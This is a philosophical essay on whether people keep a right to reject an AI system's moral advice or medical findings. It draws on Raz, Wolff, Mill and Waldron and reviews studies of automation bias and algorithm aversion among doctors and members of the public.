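The first objection combines two complaints. One is that Ruth would be no better at moral decisions without the machine. This concerns moral enhancement, the original purpose of these proposals, more than autonomy, since a person can govern her own life without getting better at it. Berber similarly says that an adviser needn't improve its users' moral skills but shouldn't erode them. The more serious complaint is that Ruth doesn't know how her values produced the advice, so she can't tell whether it reflects what she cares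 about or just how the weights happened to be set. Showing her the whole table would partly address this.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, explains why the freedom to say no might be worth so little. Like Dworkin, he ties autonomy more to values endorsed on reflection than to having alternatives, and he adds that a person needs the resolve to act on those values. Some "nudges", designs that steer people towards an option while leaving the others open, work by exploiting mental shortcuts. Lara argues that people have minimal freedom to resist these nudges, because they bypass the deliberation that resisting would require. Ruth's adviser tells her openly what it recommends, so it is not a nudge of this sort, but she could still, like Mona, be free to refuse without governing her own choice.

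### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who questioned people's opinions and left them to reach their own conclusions. The assistant has no list of values. The user answers first, the assistant tests that answer, and the user makes the final decision.

Ruth begins by saying, "Dad has to go into a home. It's the only responsible thing to do." The assistant might then do the following:

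1. **Check the facts.** It asks why she thinks he would be safer, and tells her how often residents fall in the homes she is considering.
2. **Clarify the concepts.** It asks what she means by "responsible", and to whom.
3. **Test the logic.** Ruth has said that her aunt was entitled to refuse chemotherapy because it was her own life. The assistant asks what makes Leon's case different.
4. **Test the ethical plausibility.** It sets out what the main ethical theories imply about overriding a competent person's wishes, and warns her if her view is far from common opinion or the law.
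5. **Point out personal limitations.** Data from her watch show that she slept for four hours, so it suggests that she decide tomorrow.
6. **Advise on carrying out the decision.** Once she has made up her mind, it suggests a month's trial stay and ways to raise the subject with Leon.

Perhaps the question about responsibility makes Ruth admit that she can't go on like this. That is a good reason, but she had ranked her own family life last because putting it higher seemed selfish. She may still choose the care home, as she might have with the other adviser, but now she can tell Leon her real reason. And if her brother offers to take over for half of each week, she will see at once that his offer changes things.

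Leon has no part in either conversation. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that users could share an adviser with people close to them, so that it takes those people's values into account, but this falls well short of asking Leon. If he is competent to decide, moving him requires his consent, however well Ruth reasons.

The Socratic design also has practical problems. Berber expects it to be slow, and thinks many users would lack the motivation to persist or end up with more questions than they started with. She points out that people became interested in technological moral enhancement because ordinary moral education was too slow, and the Socratic assistant looks a lot like ordinary moral education. If the care home will hold a room for Leon only until Friday, Ruth may reasonably want a recommendation.

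It is also unclear whether the assistant can be neutral. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, observe that the real Socrates had a point of view. They doubt that an assistant limited to facts, logic and a survey of ethical theories can offer much practical wisdom. They propose several "AI mentors", each trained in a different tradition, which would argue with the user and with one another. A Confucian mentor might press Ruth on what a daughter owes her father, while a Stoic one might ask which parts of the situation she can control. She would then choose among their arguments. Berber worries that so many conflicting views would overwhelm people.

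### The trouble with oracles

Volkman and Gabriels object most strongly to treating an AI system as an oracle that gives the right answers to moral questions. Such a system would require moral knowledge that nobody has yet. People could check its answers only by thinking the questions through themselves, and they might lose that ability if they relied on it. Volkman and Gabriels add that consistency, which advocates of AI advisers value highly, is not always a virtue. Rosa Parks broke the law when she refused to give up her bus seat in 1955, and an adviser consistent with existing laws and norms would have told her to give it up.

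They think advisers that leave the decision to the user face a dilemma. If the system works only from the user's existing values, it can make her more consistent but not much better. If it pushes her towards better values that she doesn't already share, she must either obey it or stay wrong, so it becomes an oracle.

The second half of the dilemma leaves out persuasion. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, thinks Savulescu and Maslen's adviser is too weak to guide behaviour, and proposes a system that presents arguments from moral theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. If Ruth changed her mind because she saw the force of one of those arguments, she would have learned something rather than obeyed. Volkman and Gabriels would rightly call this one-sided, but people often learn from one-sided arguments when they can also hear the other side.

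Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two kinds of machine by how the user learns from them. They call it "deference" when you take a friend's word that it is raining, and "inspiration" when she points at the window and you see for yourself. An authority machine gives advice for users to follow as stated, whereas an inspiration machine gives them something to think about. Landes and colleagues favour inspiration machines and consider the Socratic assistant the most promising example.

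Phrasing advice as a question isn't enough to make a machine inspiring. Landes and colleagues recognise that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is really an instruction. An assistant that asked Ruth "Would you want your own children to send you away?" would also be telling her what to do. Conversely, a blunt assertion can inspire if the user treats it as a claim to examine. Much therefore depends on the user's attitude, which the machine's designers can't fully control.

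### Is it wrong to defer on moral questions?

Philosophers had argued about moral deference before anyone proposed deferring to machines on moral questions. We take a pharmacist's word about a dose without hesitation. It seems odder for someone to say she believes eating meat is wrong because a friend told her so, and that she has no idea why it is wrong.

Landes and colleagues set out several explanations of what is wrong with deferring on moral questions. For the philosopher Alison Hills, the problem is a lack of understanding. You can learn from someone else that you shouldn't steal from a friend, but if you don't grasp why, you won't know what to do in a slightly different case. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp appeal to virtue, arguing that good character involves acting for the right reasons and that people develop it by practice. Iskra Fileva thinks that we owe it to our community to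 use our own moral judgement, and that people who habitually defer free-ride on everyone else's.

Sarah McGrath also criticises moral deference, while David Enoch defends it. The most persuasive reason to defer is the risk to other people. Suppose Ruth's friend Miriam, a hospice nurse, has repeatedly judged situations like this better than Ruth. If Ruth insists on working it out for herself and gets it wrong, Leon suffers for the sake of her moral education. Ruth's understanding matters, but it would be self-indulgent to put it ahead of what happens to him.

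Hills's argument applies to a machine as much as to a friend, because Ruth would lack the same understanding whoever gave her the answer. But it applies to only part of the advice. The value-driven adviser takes its principles from Ruth, including that her father's safety matters, so she defers to it only about how to weigh his safety against his wishes. In her situation, that is the hard moral question. Fileva's argument may be stronger against machines. Miriam's mistakes affect a few friends, but if millions of people defer to one system, they will all make its mistakes and few will be able to notice.

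The argument from risk is harder to apply to a machine. Ruth trusts Miriam because she has watched her make decisions and seen how they turned out. Showing that a machine was a better moral judge would require a standard of moral truth to measure it against. Without one, we would have to take the machine's superiority on faith, as Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue in a passage that Volkman and Gabriels quote. A machine could pass narrower tests. It might reliably detect when a tired person's reasoning has become inconsistent, which would justify Ruth in taking its warning seriously but not in letting it decide.

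Inspiration avoids much of this difficulty. Landes and colleagues imagine a scientist whose coworker always jokes that she has botched her statistics. One day the joke makes her think about her draft, and she finds a real mistake. The coworker didn't need to know anything about the draft. Similarly, a machine with no moral expertise could help Ruth by asking a question she ought to have asked herself, provided she takes it seriously enough to answer.

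### Language models as moral advisers

The early proposals were speculative, but language models have made them much easier to build. Volkman and Gabriels mention a version of GPT-3 trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, whose output Dennett experts often mistook for his own. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* combines several language models in one adviser, and describes a shift in the field from machines that make moral decisions to machines that help people make them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a similar view among scholars that advisers should help people reflect rather than act as moral arbiters.

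In 2024, Giubilini and other colleagues proposed a more personal design called iSAGE, a language model tuned on one person's ethical views and past decisions to serve as a "digital ethical twin". Landes and colleagues count it as an inspiration machine because it would help people see what they value and how that has changed. It might show Ruth that she has put everyone else first for twenty years. But if she has never questioned this habit, the twin could also present it as one of her deepest values, which is a new form of Lara and Deckers's second objection.

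People may treat any of these systems as an authority, whatever the designers intend. Landes and colleagues point to users who filed legal briefs written by language models without checking their accuracy. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2025) argue that moral progress made with a Socratic AI could still be a person's own achievement, because the system helps with the improvement without determining it. They assume that the technology works roughly as advertised, which they call an open empirical question. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's warning that it is easier to become able to act as if one had some special intelligence than to be truly enhanced. Similarly, an adviser could help Ruth make wiser decisions without making her any wiser.

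### Moral advice and factual findings

To govern a choice like this one, Ruth needs more than the right to reject the AI's advice. She needs to know which of her values the advice was based on and how easily a different ranking of them would have changed it, and she needs a chance to question that ranking. A Socratic assistant could provide these, but so could a conversation with her brother. It would be unreasonable to require this much for every choice. Someone deciding which bin to put her cup in can let a machine apply her values and ignore its advice when she likes.

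The freedom to reject comes much closer to being enough when the system's conclusions are factual, provided that the person also has evidence of how accurate they are. Suppose the system estimates that Leon has a 40% chance of a serious fall within a year if he stays at home. Ruth can accept this figure without understanding how the system reached it, as she would accept it from a geriatrician, and still decide for reasons that are entirely her own. If the system is more accurate than she is, how far she should use her freedom to reject its estimates is a separate problem.

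Many conclusions, however, combine a fact with a value judgement, as the recommendation of lung surgery did. The system can supply the 40%, but "Leon is not safe at home" also implies that 40% is too high, and whether it is too high is for Ruth and Leon to decide.

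## Does the right survive when the AI is more reliable than the person?

A right to reject an AI system's conclusions is easy to defend when the system is unreliable. Suppose instead that the hospital's system misjudges 20 of every 100 lung nodules like Diane's, and her surgeon misjudges 30. The system classifies Diane's nodule as cancer and recommends an operation, but the surgeon thinks it is an old scar. If the surgeon rejects the finding, she is probably making a mistake, and Diane could die as a result.

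The system's accuracy gives both women a good reason to listen to it, but it is less clear that its accuracy gives anyone else a right to make them comply.

### Doing what one is told

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that nobody can obey and remain autonomous. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, Wolff (1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. A gunman has power over the man whose wallet he takes, but no authority over him. Persuasion isn't authority either. Obeying means doing what someone says *because* he says it, so someone who complies with an order because he sees that it is good advice has not obeyed. An autonomous person takes responsibility for working out what he ought to do. He may therefore do what another person says, but never because the other says so.

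Diane, who chose to follow the system's recommendations about her health, seems to fail this test. Wolff discusses a similar case. He writes that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, and so gives up his autonomy on that subject. He thinks this is reasonable, and wonders whether it is ever reasonable to do anything else in a world of technical expertise. But he denies that people can hand over their responsibility along with their judgement, so Diane would still be responsible for following a bad recommendation.

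Other parts of Wolff's argument allow Diane to rely on the system without losing her autonomy. He says that an autonomous person learns about his moral obligations as one mathematician learns from another, by following the argument, whereas people have to take an explorer's reports on trust. Since this contrast concerns obligations, Diane could trust the system as she would an explorer on whether the nodule is malignant, and still work out for herself what to do about it. Wolff also imagines a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders only because everyone else is following them and confusion would be dangerous. The passenger treats the orders as one more fact about his situation, so he isn't obeying. On this reading, Diane loses her autonomy only if she follows the system's recommendation to operate without considering whether it is good advice.

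Wolff calls autonomy a person's primary obligation. But even if Diane ought to think for herself, it doesn't follow that the hospital has to let her act on what she thinks.

### Raz's theory of authority

Joseph Raz thought Wolff was wrong to assume that autonomy means deciding every issue on its merits. In Raz's view, using one's own judgement wisely sometimes means recognising that someone else's is better. He called his theory of authority the "service conception" because he thought an authority is legitimate only if it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017) sets out the theory's conditions one by one in *The Service Conception*.

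According to the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Diane's reasons include the danger of cancer, the risks of surgery, and her need for her lungs as a singer. A recommendation based on these reasons can serve her, but one that the vendor has tilted towards expensive operations doesn't, even when it happens to be right. The system has no information about her singing, so its finding satisfies the dependence thesis more easily than its recommendation does. Kirby's version also requires the authority itself to try to weigh the reasons. An image classifier arguably doesn't try to do anything, although the developers who chose how many false alarms to accept were weighing something on behalf of patients they had never met.

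Under Raz's *normal justification thesis*, an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons that apply to her by trying to follow its directives than by not doing so. The error rates suggest that the system has this authority over the surgeon on the finding. It would not have it over a radiologist who misjudged only 10 nodules in 100. Raz accepted that authority can vary with expertise in this way, and his example in *The Morality of Freedom* is an expert pharmacologist who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Diane can't read scans, so the system is far more reliable than she is, but her real alternative is to rely on her surgeon or a second radiologist. The recommendation also depends on how much Diane values her voice, and it has no comparable error rate.

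Raz's *pre-emption thesis* is the main challenge to a right to reject. According to the thesis, a legitimate directive replaces a person's own reasons on the matter, so she shouldn't weigh it against them. Suppose the surgeon notices that the nodule has smooth edges, which suggests a scar. The system had the same image. If she weighs the edges against its finding, she reopens a question that it answers better than she does.

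A little arithmetic shows why this is persuasive. Suppose the surgeon and the system are both wrong about the same 10 of the 100 nodules. They then disagree about 30, and the system is right about 20 of those. If she always defers to the system, she gets 20 of the 30 right. If she follows her own view in half of them, chosen at random, she gets about 15 right. She can do better than the system only if she can tell when it is wrong, which is a different skill from reading scans.

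Under Raz's account of pre-emption, people may still reflect on the merits of a directive as much as they like, provided they don't act on their conclusions, so the surgeon could disbelieve the finding and say so in the notes. Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly, and anyone can see this without redoing the sum. He took no position on whether clearly mistaken directives are binding, but he pointed out that authority could still serve its purpose if they weren't. In that case, the surgeon could reject a report of a nodule in a lobe that a colleague removed last year, without rereading the scan.

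Quigley, writing about obedience to the state, argues that the theory doesn't justify pre-emption. If authority is meant to produce better results, an automatic habit of obeying that people can break is likely to do better than excluding their own reasons. A surgeon with this habit would follow the system unless something struck her as odd. That would improve results if the system really was wrong more often in those cases, but otherwise she would again be rejecting its conclusions at random.

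Raz's theory also includes what Kirby calls the *independence condition*, under which authority is legitimate only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. On some matters deciding for oneself is more important, because people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships, and they can't do this if somebody else chooses for them. Whether Diane should risk her voice for a better chance of a long life is one of these matters. The condition gives little support to the surgeon's claim to decide whether the nodule is malignant, because she isn't shaping her own life when she classifies it.

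### Knowing that the system is better

The system might be more reliable without anyone in the hospital being able to tell. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, argued that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to the people under it, because they can't dependably benefit from an authority they can't reliably recognise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that they don't have to understand the authority's reasoning, but they do have to be able to assess its track record. Rost worries that they couldn't do this with a machine whose abilities far exceeded theirs.

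Diane's case is easier because, although she can't follow the system's reasoning, she can read pathologists' findings on the nodules that surgeons remove. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) accepts that medicine can measure the accuracy of machine guidance over time through statistical studies and randomised trials, but adds that few other fields can. Even in medicine the record has gaps, because no pathologist examines a nodule that the system calls harmless and the surgeon leaves in place. An error of that kind may take years to show up. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani doubts that people can generally know that an authority meets Raz's conditions.

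Kirby finds an inconsistency in Raz that matters for the right to reject an AI's conclusions. Some of Raz's writings suggest that an authority is legitimate only if the person subject to it reliably believes that it is, and others suggest that her belief is irrelevant. If belief is required, people under authority still rely on their own judgement, because it led them to accept the authority, but an AI system has no authority over a patient who distrusts it. If belief isn't required, the system can have authority over her whatever she thinks, but Raz can no longer reply to Wolff that people who accept authority still judge for themselves. Kirby thinks Raz must choose between the two. A hospital that wanted to bind unwilling patients would need the second version, and would have to give up the reply to Wolff.

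### Authority over belief

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's argument about authority over action to cover belief. Suppose someone conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski argues that the expert's belief should then replace the person's own reasons on the question instead of being added to them, though the person still judges for herself whether the expert is more reliable.

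Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether people should treat accurate AI systems in this way and concludes that they shouldn't. One danger is that users will assume that a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account. Another is that a system shows no hesitation or self-doubt, so its users may not notice when it has gone wrong. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has nothing to replace it with. Lange proposes that users treat the output as one reason among others. In practice, they should withhold deference in four situations:

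- The question falls outside the area in which someone has validated the system. The hospital may have bought a scanner that the developers never tested.
- Evidence points to bias or recurring errors, such as a series of old scars that the system called tumours.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. The surgeon, with her 30 errors, doesn't count, but a chest radiologist might.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. Diane may have mentioned that she had pneumonia last winter.

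In every other situation, the user defers. This brings Lange closer to Zagzebski than his criticisms suggest. If the surgeon has only her own impression of the same scan, none of the four exceptions applies and she must defer, although her impression is surely part of her evidence. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, starts from the opposite side, with a partial defence of pre-emption, and also permits disagreement with an authority in only a limited range of cases. A right to reject the AI's conclusions has most of its practical value in the four exceptions, and the last is hard to use unless the hospital tells the surgeon what information the system had.

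### Can a machine be an authority?

All this assumes that an AI system can have authority. On some accounts, an authority over belief must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Lange prefers accounts that require only superior reliability and the ability to help, and argues that if AI systems already serve people as authorities, the stricter accounts are mistaken. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies both that AI systems can have genuine expertise and that high accuracy obliges people to rely on them. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to another critic that a system needn't be an expert to be a source of authority and trust, and that it could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

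If the system's record is good and the case is ordinary, the surgeon should believe its finding, whether or not philosophers call the system an authority. A thermometer has no beliefs, yet a reading of 40 degrees gives a nurse excellent reason to believe that a patient has a fever.

Commanding is different. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) identify several elements of Raz's conception of authority, including the capacity to issue directives and the intention that people treat them as reasons to act. They argue that language models have no intentions, but that law doesn't need an intention behind it, so a machine's text can be law. In one of their examples, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed in November 2023 that ChatGPT had written an entire act that the city council had adopted. He had kept this quiet because he thought his colleagues would otherwise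 have refused even to vote on it.

The example supports their point about authorship better than it supports any claim that the machine had authority. The text on the councillor's screen had no legal force until the council, which was entitled to legislate, adopted it. Similarly, a system's recommendation to "operate" binds nobody until a hospital adopts a rule that surgeons must follow the system. The surgeon then answers to the hospital and can ask it to justify the rule.

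Being right doesn't entitle an AI system to obedience. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone who knows better is entitled to be in charge. Rost also draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's analysis of accountability, in which an accountable institution makes its reasoning accessible, has to justify itself to someone, and can suffer consequences for failing. An AI system might make its reasoning accessible, but only the people behind it can answer for its mistakes or bear the consequences. So even if a system is reliable enough that the surgeon ought to believe it, she isn't obliged to obey it.

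### A right to do wrong

Suppose Diane ought to have the operation. The finding is sound, the risk to her voice is small, and she would refuse only to annoy her sister, who has told her to accept. Does she still have a right to refuse?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that people can have a right to do what they ought not to do. In one of his examples, a man wins a lottery, spends everything on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. He acts badly, but it would be wrong to stop him. In Hohfeld's terms, he has a claim that others not interfere, though morally he has no liberty to spend the money that way. Waldron reasons that rights protect choices in areas important to people's lives. If rights covered only the morally correct options, people could choose only between options that were equally good or trivial.

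The claim that a person ought to follow the AI is different from the claim that others may make them follow it. Better accuracy strengthens the first claim, but the second also requires a reason why other people may interfere, and accuracy alone doesn't provide one.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of such a reason. *On Liberty* (1859) holds that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. Diane's lung cancer endangers nobody else. If she instead had an infectious disease and refused isolation, an accurate test could help to justify confining her, because she would endanger other people.

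A reliable AI weakens one of Mill's arguments. He thought that individuals usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere, so interference tends to go wrong. If a system could predict better than Diane how she would feel a year after each choice, this argument would be much weaker. Mill also argued that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is hers, even when it isn't the best in itself. That argument doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. Anyone who defends the right to reject only because machines make mistakes should expect the right to shrink as the machines improve.

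Mill's example of an unsafe bridge helps show when others may interfere with a person's choice. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger of collapse, others should warn him and let him decide whether crossing is worth the risk. An AI system's findings nearly always concern a risk of harm rather than a certainty. The surgeon may insist that Diane hear the finding, even if she would rather not talk about it, and may try hard to change her mind, but Diane may still choose to take the risk.

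### Deciding for someone else

Suppose a benefits officer has to decide whether a man named Owen is too ill to work. An AI system with a better record than the officer on such claims concludes that Owen qualifies. The officer has a hunch that Owen is exaggerating and denies the claim.

The arguments that protected Diane barely protect the officer. The officer's choice may be important, but to Owen's life rather than her own, so Waldron's reason for a right to do wrong doesn't apply. Mill's limit does apply, because a wrong refusal harms someone else. Deciding whether Owen can pay his rent doesn't make the officer the author of her own life either. If requiring officers to follow the system would produce fewer mistakes, an officer can't object that the requirement violates her autonomy.

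A better objection appeals to Owen's interests. He is entitled both to a correct decision and to have it made by somebody with the right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions have discussed fairness at length but neglected what entitles those in control to decide. They add that some writers confuse this entitlement with public acceptance. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that justifying a decision on its merits doesn't show that the decision-maker had proper authority or used a legitimate procedure. A correct refusal could still wrong Owen if it came from a system that no one had authorised to judge him.

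This gives Owen a reason to want an official who can overrule the system, hear his case and answer for the result, but it doesn't let the officer disregard the system as she pleases. She would need grounds she could state to Owen and her superiors, and a hunch would not be enough. Accountability could even count against her discretion if a legislature openly authorised a binding system and gave Owen a good way to contest its conclusions.

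Diane's surgeon is like the officer when she judges the scan, because Diane suffers if the surgeon is wrong. A father who refuses an operation for his young daughter is like the officer too. He has authority over her treatment for her sake, and his preferences about how to live his own life don't justify letting her cancer grow. The difference between Diane and the officer therefore depends less on public office than on who has to live with the decision.

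### Giving up the right in advance

People can waive many of their rights, and Diane may want to waive this one. She knows she panics in hospitals. Before the scan, she signs a statement saying that if the system recommends surgery, the surgeon should operate, even if Diane refuses on the day.

Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who wanted to hear the Sirens and told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. Diane is trying to give up the power to withdraw her consent, a power patients normally keep. This goes further than her earlier policy of following the system, which she could drop whenever she liked.

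The case for enforcing her statement is that people can direct their own lives by binding themselves. In Frankfurt's terms, Diane doesn't want her fear to move her to act. If nobody holds her to her decision, she may act on it anyway, and her considered choice will have had no effect. Wolff also thought that people can forfeit their autonomy over one question, for a limited time, or even for life.

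But it is often hard to tell panic from a change of mind. Diane may refuse on the day of the operation because she is terrified, or because she realized overnight that her voice matters more to her than she had thought. If panic has left her unable to understand the choice, the surgeon may reasonably be guided by the statement she signed earlier. If she still understands it, operating means cutting into a competent woman who is saying no, which is serious even though she signed. A mistaken postponement is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken operation.

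A further weakness of promising to follow an AI system is that the person doesn't know what it will recommend. Ulysses knew exactly what he was agreeing to, but Diane may have agreed to surgery on one lobe or to the removal of a whole lung. The system may also change after she promises, and if the vendor updates it in March, the error rates she studied in January describe a different product. On Raz's theory, her reason to defer lasts only as long as the system serves her better than the alternatives, which she can't check once and for all.

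Mill thought that nobody should enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, because he would give up all future use of the liberty that is supposed to justify letting him choose. Agreeing to one operation is nothing like slavery, but a lifelong, irrevocable promise to accept whatever treatment a machine recommends comes closer, because it would take a whole area of life out of Diane's control. She can reasonably make a standing choice to follow the system, and she may be foolish to abandon it on a whim. But as long as she is competent, others should let her revoke it without asking whether her reasons are good.

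If she permanently loses that competence, revocation no longer works in the same way. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier wishes of a person with dementia should govern her care, because they express her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice the interests of the patient who now exists. Diane's statement would be weak evidence even on Dworkin's view, because "do what the system recommends" mostly shows that she trusted the system. Her doctors would learn more about what mattered to her from "I would rather die than lose my voice." Someone would still have to check whether the recommendation fitted her values, and be able to reject it on her behalf.

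The surgeon can't waive her power to overrule the AI in the same way, because she holds that power for her patients. She may not promise the vendor that she will always follow its system, even to save time. The hospital could take the power away from her if patients did better as a result, but it would then need someone else with the authority to suspend the rule if the system started to fail.

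## Do people reject an AI's conclusions when they should?

Diane's surgeon makes more mistakes than the hospital's system, so she can improve on its findings only if she can tell which of them are wrong. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, often by deliberately giving them bad advice and counting how many follow it.

### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission and errors of omission. A surgeon makes an error of commission if she operates because the system labels a harmless scar "cancer", although a ten-year-old scan shows the same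 scar. She makes an error of omission if she misses a tumour because the system marked nothing. A right to reject conclusions does little to prevent errors of omission, because the system gives her no conclusion to reject.

People also reject good algorithms. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) contrasts this with a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore, who found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's on structured tasks.

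One person can show both tendencies if she judges the system as a whole rather than each finding. Suppose the surgeon has never caught the system in a mistake. In February it marks an old scar as a tumour, and she follows it and never learns that it was wrong. In March it marks an ordinary blood vessel as a tumour, and she recognises the error at once. She stops trusting the system, and in April she rejects its correct finding of a cancer.

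*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors sometimes accepted an AI's wrong answers and sometimes failed to adopt its right ones. Each of 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor failed to adopt its answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). The doctors' accuracy still rose from 71% to 83%, because cases where only CORA was right were much more common than cases where only the doctor was.

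### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. The experiment had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists might have made some of these mistakes without any suggestion, since these figures don't include a comparison with unaided reading.

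*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half saw unaltered recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors in the unaltered group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those in the group with errors. The gap was 18 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

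These averages don't show how many doctors followed the wrong advice. They probably understate its effect on those who read it, because half of the treatment group's cases contained no planted error and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

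Pathologists did much better in a trial of a lung-cancer model. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting the wrong prediction harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in only 12 of those. Some of the other wrong predictions may have done no harm only because the pathologist would have been wrong anyway. Even so, the result suggests that specialists with the slide in front of them can resist many of a model's mistakes. People may be more likely to accept errors that researchers plant than errors that a good system makes on its own.

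It is also unclear how well the experiments predict behaviour in a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of diagnostic support from language models have used written cases or structured tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

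### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave tested members of the public on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

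| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence in their answers higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes people who never opened the chat.

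The label "surrender" is also stronger than the evidence supports. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender when someone consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer. That would include both someone who copied the answer without reading the justification and someone who read it carefully and found it convincing. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on an intelligence test followed them less often. Those patterns are consistent with a lack of scrutiny, but also with a reasonable belief that chatbots are good at arithmetic.

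### What helps people catch mistakes?

An explanation may help the surgeon notice that the system's reasons for diagnosing cancer are bad, but it can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a test of AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

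Citations had a similar effect in the study by Chanda and colleagues, where doctors judged whether each of CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. But doctors who had been wrong adopted CORA's right answers 77% of the time when they saw support and 34% of the time when they didn't.

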